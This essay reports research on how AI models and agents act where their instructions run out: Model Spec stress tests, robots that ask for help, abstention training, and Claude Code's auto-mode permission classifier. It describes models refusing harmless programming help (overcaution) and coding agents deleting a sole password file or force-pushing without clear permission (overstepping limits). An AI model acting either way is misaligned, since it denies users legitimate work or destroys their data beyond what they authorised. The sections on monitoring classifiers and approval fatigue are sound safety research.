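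In some of these cases, the principles contradicted each other. The Spec told models to assume users had good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. When a request could have come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, answering broke one principle and refusing broke the other. Other cases depended on interpretation. Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another the market. The judges found that neither answer was objective, but it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

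A different kind of gap appeared when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, so the Spec covered the danger but did not distinguish useful refusals from useless ones.

### What agreement between models can hide

In the scenarios where OpenAI's models agreed most, all five still failed together 0.7% of the time. That rate is low, but there could be many such scenarios. If nine in ten scenarios were like this and the rest were highly divisive, about 40% of the unanimous failures would occur in the high-agreement scenarios. A tester who reviewed only the divisive scenarios would miss those failures.

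In one such case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges counted this as a failure because the Spec required models to present views from any point on a range of opinion and included an example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company. Many people would prefer the refusal. The models' agreement can't show whether they shared a blind spot about the Spec or the Spec failed to express what people want.

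The judges were also not independent of the models. OpenAI's o3 both judged answers and supplied some of them, and Claude 4 Opus, one of the 12 models, wrote scenarios and scales. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. The three judges scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues checked these disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the Spec, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two established theories.

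High disagreement between models can also have causes other than a gap in the principles. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's more often favoured efficiency, and the two companies may want different things from their models. Sometimes models were plainly at fault. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each named a presidential candidate when an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, and several models refused harmless programming help because it involved code that the Rust language labels "unsafe". Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose cases for review, but a person has to work out what caused it in each case.

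The percentages are also weak evidence about value coverage in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues designed every scenario to create a conflict, and pairs of values drawn at random may not reflect what users ask. The models that wrote the scenarios refused many dangerous topics, so real biological and chemical risks were underrepresented. A tester could estimate coverage by applying the same method to a random sample of real requests and having people judge some of the answers on which the models agree.

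### Judgment where the instructions run out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

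Like Anthropic, OpenAI therefore relies on the model's judgment in the untested situations where the coverage rule would have it stop. But the revision limits that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions too literally and against a model "privately" deciding what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

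This is stricter than the coverage rule in one respect, because the revised Spec leaves the decision to the user however accurate the model is, while the coverage rule would let a model that had proved good at predicting such regrets act on its predictions. Mowshowitz also describes guidance for the model to check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed.

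He finds the five values sensible but notes that they often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers. An example in which every value favors the same answer doesn't show a model or a tester what to do when honesty would upset someone or when respecting a choice would allow harm. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are closer to what is missing. An agent that tidies files depends heavily on the principle about controlling side effects. He also regrets that OpenAI moved this principle from the Spec's highest level to one that users can explicitly override, although he reports an AI model's opinion that the move makes no practical difference.

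OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Testing may also become harder, because the judges in the stress test often disagreed about a Spec with more explicit rules and may disagree more about whether a model used good judgment.

### When people disagree with one another

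Using people as the outside check works best if they agree. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The formula for training a reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would produce the same difference if every rater were undecided and chose the blunt answer seven times in ten, so the difference doesn't distinguish a divided public from a mild preference that everyone shares. In both cases, a language model that maximises the score will always be blunt, which 30% of a divided public would dislike every time.

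A panel of reward models would not reveal the division among people, because all of its members could learn the difference of 0.85 correctly and agree perfectly. To find the division, the tester has to ask several people about the same answers and keep their responses separate. If people divide into stable groups, the model may be able to learn which answer suits which user. Tailoring answers this way doesn't work for a decision that affects everyone at once, such as how a team arranges its shared archive.

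Companies have begun to ask the public about their written principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and made changes where they did not. This broad agreement is encouraging, but people who endorse both honesty and kindness can still disagree about what to tell a friend when the two conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar exercise with 1,002 participants in which different groups prioritized conflicting values.

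*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that such conflicts are political. The people affected have different interests and unequal power, so somebody has to decide whose view prevails, and more accurate measurement can't replace that decision. A team could vote on how to arrange its archive or let a manager decide. Once the team has decided, it can easily test whether an agent knows the decision.

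### Choices with no settled answer

Ruth Chang's idea of parity raises the same difficulty for a single person. Suppose someone can't say that law would be a better or worse career for them than graphic design. If the two careers were exactly equal, adding £500 a year to the lawyer's salary should make law the better choice. If the extra money doesn't settle the matter, they were not equal.

No reward function can represent this. If it scores the two careers differently, it ranks one above the other, and if it scores them equally, any improvement to one puts that one ahead. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Keeping a separate score for each value only postpones the problem, since someone still has to weigh the scores to reach a decision.

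Chang distinguishes these hard choices from cases where a person doesn't know which of two options is better, or can't compare them at all. In those cases, nothing about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin. In a hard choice, she argues, how the options compare never justifies tossing one. The person should decide what to stand for, and a machine that picks at random or follows a tiny difference in scores takes that decision away from them.

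She is trying to build systems that recognise such cases. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which her team is working on simplified models that flag hard choices for people. When two job candidates are on a par, for example, the system would refer the decision to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most for the post, and its answer would also shape how the system handles later cases.

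A system has no obvious way to recognise parity. A person who chooses each option half the time might find them equal, lack information, or face a hard choice. The salary example suggests a test. If a team is evenly split between arranging its archive by client and by year, a tester could make one option slightly cheaper and ask again. If the two were equal, most people should now choose the cheaper one. If the team remains split, the options may be on a par, although inattentive people would give the same result.

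Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once can't identify these cases. Such an agent can list the options that no other option beats on every objective. But the list may include a job candidate who types slightly faster than the others and is much worse at everything else, and rejecting that candidate is not a hard choice. Wang also argues that relying on a human isn't enough in many settings where agents make decisions. If an agent must act within seconds, nobody has time to reflect on what they value, so people would have to settle such choices in advance or keep the agent out of that work.

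## Models and robots that decline or ask when they are unsure

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could start a fire. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a system called KnowNo for such situations. A language model proposes possible next steps, and the robot asks a person unless exactly one of them is plausible. The system judges plausibility using earlier cases that people have labelled with the correct step. As in the coverage rule, outside measurement limits what the robot does on its own.

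### Turning labelled cases into a threshold

KnowNo has the language model write four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then shows the model all five, labelled A to E, and asks which is correct. The probabilities the model gives to the five letters serve as scores. These scores can't be read directly as the chance that an option is correct, because a model may give 0.9 to options that are right only half the time.

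*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that corrects for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the steps. With 100 labelled calibration cases and a 10% error target, they are:

1. For each case, subtract the score of the correct option from 1. The result is large when the model rated the correct option poorly.
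2. Sort the 100 results from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 101 by 0.9 and round up, which gives 91. The 91st smallest result is the threshold.
4. In a new case, keep every option for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. When the plastic bowl scores 0.65 and the metal one 0.25, it keeps both and asks. When they score 0.85 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

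The method works because the new case comes from the same source as the other 100. Its result is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls in the first 91 is 91/101, or just over 90%. Whenever it does, the correct option is among those the robot keeps.

This argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. If the scores are poor, the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. It still met the target for choosing correct steps, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

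The 90% figure is an average over all the sets of calibration cases that a tester might draw, so the rate for any one set could be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest score that a correct option received at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

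### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the correct steps | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed the task when never allowed to ask | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which it asked for help | 92% | 67% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot worked without help in only 8% of trials. The researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so ordinary requests might need fewer questions. With a simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined score passed a limit, the robot asked for help in every sorting trial and in 81% of kitchen trials.

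The kitchen robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the step it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person always answers correctly.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. It adds a "none of the above" option and uses conformal prediction to narrow the options. If one outcome remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks which the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks someone to guide its arm and learns from the correction. This saves people from answering questions about what they want when the problem is the robot's lack of skill.

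An unsure robot sometimes only needs a better view. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) has a robot move and look again before it decides whether to ask, since a person's answer can't reveal an object the robot has never seen, such as a second bowl. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and recording which ones fail, because an uncertain early step can make all the later steps fail.

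### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Distribution shift can break this guarantee. In the folder with 95% temporary files and 5% contracts, an agent just meets a 90% target if it keeps the right action among its options for 93% of the temporary files and 40% of the contracts. In a folder where half the files are contracts, the same agent keeps the right action among its options for only 66.5% of files. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when easy cases are too common in the calibration set, the threshold is too low for harder cases.

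Several methods try to repair this:

- *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration cases that will be more common in use. Here each contract would count ten times and each temporary file about half. This works if the tester knows the new mix or can estimate it well.
- *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a threshold that holds for every shift up to a stated size, which someone has to choose in advance.
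- Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, estimate the damage from new cases that nobody has labelled. They note that the same-source condition is hard to verify and often fails in practice.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses the method for a different purpose, but it includes a theorem that limits how much a shift can weaken the guarantee. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the two sources, the guarantee falls by at most ρ. Going from 5% to 50% contracts is a shift of 0.45, so a 90% guarantee falls to 45%. The agent in the example does better than 45%, but the tester couldn't have guaranteed that it would.

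None of these methods helps with a kind of case that has no examples in the calibration set. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which applies conformal methods to damaged robots, states that its guarantee doesn't cover damage outside the population used for calibration. The paper also includes a check for unusual robots, but the check isn't guaranteed to detect them.

The most useful variant for the coverage rule may be the one Angelopoulos and Bates call group-balanced, which gives each group of cases its own threshold. The tester would calibrate contracts and temporary files separately. With a 10% error target, a group needs at least 9 labelled cases, and with a 0.1% target it needs at least 999. If there are fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a position past the end of the list, so the agent has to keep every option and ask. The agent would therefore ask about an untested kind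 of file, as the coverage rule requires, provided it can tell which kind it is looking at.

### When a language model should decline to answer

A language model that answers factual questions can say "I don't know" instead of asking for help. Two numbers describe how it uses this option:

answer rate = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

A model that can decline to answer should be judged on both how many questions it answers and how often those answers are right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over 100 questions, the first gives about 5 correct answers and almost no wrong ones, while the second gives 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Which model is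 better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 and an error loses 1 + λ. By the folder agent's rule for deleting a file, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right should therefore answer when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 83% for a penalty of 5, 96% for 25 and 99% for 100. The bold model scores better than the cautious one until the penalty reaches about 8.

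*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether models follow this logic. It gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything with a 10% error rate averages −9.1 points a question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

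Training probably explains much of this. Models often learn from rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can only help. Ravikumar (2026) finds the same incentive in four widely used benchmarks in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. None of them gives credit for declining, while a random guess on a four-choice test earns 0.25 on average. Ravikumar adds that later training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models, so the newest ones may respond better to a stated penalty.

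### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. Trained with penalties from 1 to 5, it got less than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to some extent which puzzles it could solve.

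On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, but the model declined to answer 34% of the questions. It lost about three correct answers for every wrong one it avoided, so this caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The penalty is a poor way to control how often a model declines. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model still answered about 90% of the easy puzzles, but with a penalty of 20 it declined everything. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate barely changed. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose.

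A separate confidence estimate gives more control. The model answers every question, and the system withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below a threshold. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the system withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, the remaining 70 answers contain 15 errors, a selective risk of 21%. The risk can fall further if the system gets better at choosing what to withhold or the model gets more answers right.

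Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to find out why training a model to abstain works. They compared a trained model with a good outside estimate at the same answer rate. For each, about 84% of the declined questions were ones the original model had got wrong. The trained model had a lower selective risk only because it was better at answering questions. So they trained a model for accuracy alone and added an outside threshold. Its selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than the trained abstainer's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. This setup suits the coverage rule because a tester can adjust the threshold for each kind of task without retraining the model.

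A threshold set outside the model still depends on the data the tester used to calibrate it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On the trivia questions they built it for, the share of questions answered rose from 20% to 31%, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of factual questions, its average score was lower than if it had declined them all.

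Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained the confidence estimate itself. Earlier methods pushed a model's stated confidence towards 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Their method sorts a batch of answers by confidence, finds the cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit, and rewards correct answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it. With the error rate on answered questions (selective risk) limited to 5%, the share of mathematics questions that the model could answer rose from 0.8% to 42.4%. When they trained on Wikipedia questions and tested on other subjects, the share rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

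### Agents that explain why they stopped

An agent that stops without explanation leaves the user to work out what went wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish a vague refusal, such as "I need more information", from an informed one that names what is missing. If a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", an informed refusal asks which Sarah, how much and for what reason. They list three situations in which an agent should pause:

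- It lacks information that the action requires.
- It can't confirm something the action depends on, such as whether the previous step worked.
- The action would have major consequences, and the user hasn't approved it.

They tested seven models as agents in 144 simulated tasks involving staff records and computer infrastructure. In 120 of these, something was missing and the agent should have stopped. The other 24 were matching tasks with the missing piece supplied. The agents worked without special instructions, with a written policy in the prompt, or with a checkpoint, which is software outside the model that examines each action before it happens. A separate model inside the checkpoint judges from the conversation whether the user has approved the action. In each cell below, the left-hand figure is the share of hazardous tasks stopped and the right-hand figure is the share of safe tasks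 completed:

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the written policy, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint stopped the most hazardous actions for every model, and all its refusals named the problem because the software attaches a reason to each one. Without any policy, only about half of Llama's refusals did.

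The differences between conditions are large, but 24 safe tasks are too few to rank the models, since each task accounts for about four percentage points. Someone must also list which fields each tool requires and which actions need approval before the checkpoint can work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for an agent with hundreds of them.

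Missing approval is the closest of the three situations to a question about what the user wants, but the checkpoint only tests for evidence that the user has said yes. An agent could pass all of these tests without being able to predict anything its user would approve of.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about wishes

Most of these tests have known correct answers, such as the answer to a trivia question or whether a payroll form lists an amount. A model that learns to decline when it is likely to be wrong about facts can therefore still be overconfident about what people want. As *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out, a robot given an ambiguous instruction can't verify which action the user means, so KnowNo needs calibration cases whose correct actions are known. Someone has to supply those answers when the uncertainty is about what people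 want.

KnowNo's food-sorting task is a small test of this kind. The robot had to put food that a person liked on a blue plate and food they disliked on a green one. The prompt included only some of the person's tastes, such as that they liked corn and disliked peaches, and the robot had to infer the rest or ask. But the person was simulated, with a list of likes and dislikes for 28 toy items that never changed, and the robot didn't have to consider anyone else's preferences.

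Yuan and colleagues also tested tasks in which the user leaves a preference unstated. In one, the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten of the robot's planned movements put the block on the right, a model that only compares them with the instruction tends to choose one and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. They instead had the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each, and then score the options under each meaning. If the model gives left-handedness a 10% chance, roughly 10% of the total score goes to "none of the above". This reduced overconfidence, but only for meanings that the model listed.

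In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A model that was unsure passed the pair to a stronger model or left it unjudged. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their system judged almost 80% of the pairs and guaranteed more than 80% agreement on those. A tester could use the same approach to limit an agent according to its knowledge of human values, letting it decide alone only where it agrees with people often enough.

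As with reward models, however, a high average rate of agreement can hide disagreement among people. If nine members of a team always agree and the tenth always wants the opposite, an agent can agree with 90% of the team and still override the same person every time. A high rate of agreement also does not show that the agent recognises cases in which people have no settled preference.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to this by asking models about preferences that the available information leaves open, as when someone has ranked only some of the options. The right response is that the answer is uncertain, but models made predictable assumptions, such as filling in the rest of a ranking alphabetically. Explicitly offering "uncertain" as a choice solved the problem in only some settings. The paper also cites a finding that models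 don't reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them recognise the hard choices that Chang describes.

A fuller test for the tidying agent would start with real files and ask everyone affected, separately and before they see what the agent would do. It would ask them again a few weeks later and let them say that they are undecided. The right response then depends on what they say:

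| What the team members say | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| They agree, and the files show why | Act |
| They agree, but for a reason the files don't show | Ask |
| They disagree, and keep to their answers | Refer the decision to whoever settles such disputes |
| They change their answers or are undecided | Leave the file alone and return the choice to them |

The team, not the tester, would set the penalty for each mistake. The test would also need plenty of cases where the agent should act without asking, because otherwise an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. An agent should get full credit for asking only if it asks about the right thing. For example, asking "Is this contract part of a dispute?" could resolve the agent's uncertainty, but asking "Are you sure?" probably wouldn't.

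Such a test would take people many hours. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step robot cases. At that speed, ten team members who each judged 400 files twice would need 30 hours in total. They would actually need longer, because deciding whether anyone will ever need a contract again takes more time than deciding which bowl a robot should heat.

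## A coding agent limited to what its user has authorised

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets its evidence about what people want from what the user has said in the session. This takes less effort than judging files for 30 hours, which few teams will do before they let an agent work. The agent edits files, runs commands and contacts other computers. In manual mode, it asks the user before most of these actions, while in auto mode a second AI model reviews the riskier ones in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and it is now the starting mode for new terminal sessions on every plan, according to the product's documentation page *Permission modes*.

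### Three tiers of permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run freely. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would let the agent run almost any command.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Developers can review them with version control, software that records successive versions of a project and can restore earlier ones.
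- Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. This includes most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It compares each action with a list of things to block, a list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. A version Anthropic tried that was given only the actions missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

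If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The first two tiers require very little knowledge of human values. Reading a file changes nothing, and an unwanted edit can be undone, like the recoverable file in the folder example. The user's wishes matter most in the third tier.

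### Permission in place of prediction

In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, stored either only on the developer's own computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

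The agent might have guessed correctly. If 95% of people who make this request also want the server tidied, an agent relying on its knowledge of human values would weigh that figure against the harm of a wrong deletion. The classifier instead checks for evidence that the user gave permission. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Here the user chose the goal, but the agent chose the server, the pattern and the permanent deletion. Similarly, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job might belong to someone else.

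An approval has to be specific. To permit a *force push*, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, the user has to name the branch. "You can force-push" is not enough, according to Anthropic's documentation. The approval then covers that one action, unless the user makes it a standing permission. A prohibition such as "don't push" applies until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. However, Claude Code doesn't store prohibitions as rules. The classifier rereads them in the conversation each time it checks an action, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long session.

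One large advantage of permission over value knowledge is that people can agree on what counts as evidence for it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two in which the written evidence gave valid permission and two in which it did not. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Three security experts, working separately, all agreed on 186 of the 200 situations. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.91, compared with 0.42 for the AI judges who applied OpenAI's Model Spec, though the two groups judged different things.

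Jing and colleagues also showed that whether an operation is permitted is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. They tested eight automated reviewers on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden operations. A model built to detect unsafe content let through all the permitted operations and 72 of the forbidden ones, because nothing in the operations themselves distinguished the two groups. Two other reviewers judged all 160 correctly. In these tests, though, the evidence of what was permitted was written down, and most users of a coding agent never write out their wishes this way.

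In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that a better model alone can't close this gap. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out the user's circumstances and unstated limits, and a model can't recover information that is in neither the request nor its surroundings. They conclude that people have to express their intentions directly.

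Permission is an imperfect substitute for knowledge of human values. A user may welcome an action they never thought to request, or regret one they requested explicitly. For example, if a user tells the agent to delete a particular branch without knowing that it holds the only copy of a colleague's work, the agent will destroy that work by doing exactly what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's default lists fill some of the gap with general assumptions about what users will accept. Anthropic can change these assumptions without hearing from any user. In March, the examples of blocked actions included pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. The current documentation allows pushes to the default branch, which is usually the main branch, subject to checks on their content. Under the coverage rule, a company would make such a change only after comparing the classifier's decisions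 with what a sample of users wanted.

### When a vague instruction passes for consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reasons about the actions the quick check flagged.

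| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 actions the slower stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through roughly one more overeager action. A needless block usually takes the agent only one more attempt, so the slower stage is worth using if the extra overeager action does less harm than 810 such blocks, but not if it deletes a company's customer database.

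With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had authorised the action. For example, it took the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its disadvantages. The company called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

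Auto mode did much worse in a test made up entirely of vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Some of those were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous. The two results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people state what they want.

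The agent has the same difficulty before any classifier is involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks with the permission checks switched off. One task was to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

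Qu and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 76 such tasks, differing only in whether the request stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 4% of runs when the limits were stated and 16% to 21% when they were not, depending on the model. The researchers had chosen these tasks by hand, and in a larger and more varied set the effect for one model shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 3. Still, a test of value knowledge has to avoid hints such as stated limits.

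### When people do the approving

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use ask people to approve actions as they arise. The drawback of manual approval is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Manual approval otherwise looks safer than relying on the classifier, because the user knows what they want and the classifier has to infer it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If only 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention directly, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while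 the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

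Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no code to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about dangerous commands. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether a vague request permits an action. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands.

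Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work they were doing, and an AI model graded the harm.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed the rest to people, including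 all seven that went beyond the tasks, and people blocked 53.9% of those seven.

Wording may partly explain why Yan's results differ from Anthropic's. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a computer command. Fatigue can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The lack of personal stakes can't fully explain it either, because Yan's participants also weren't using their own accounts.

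A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

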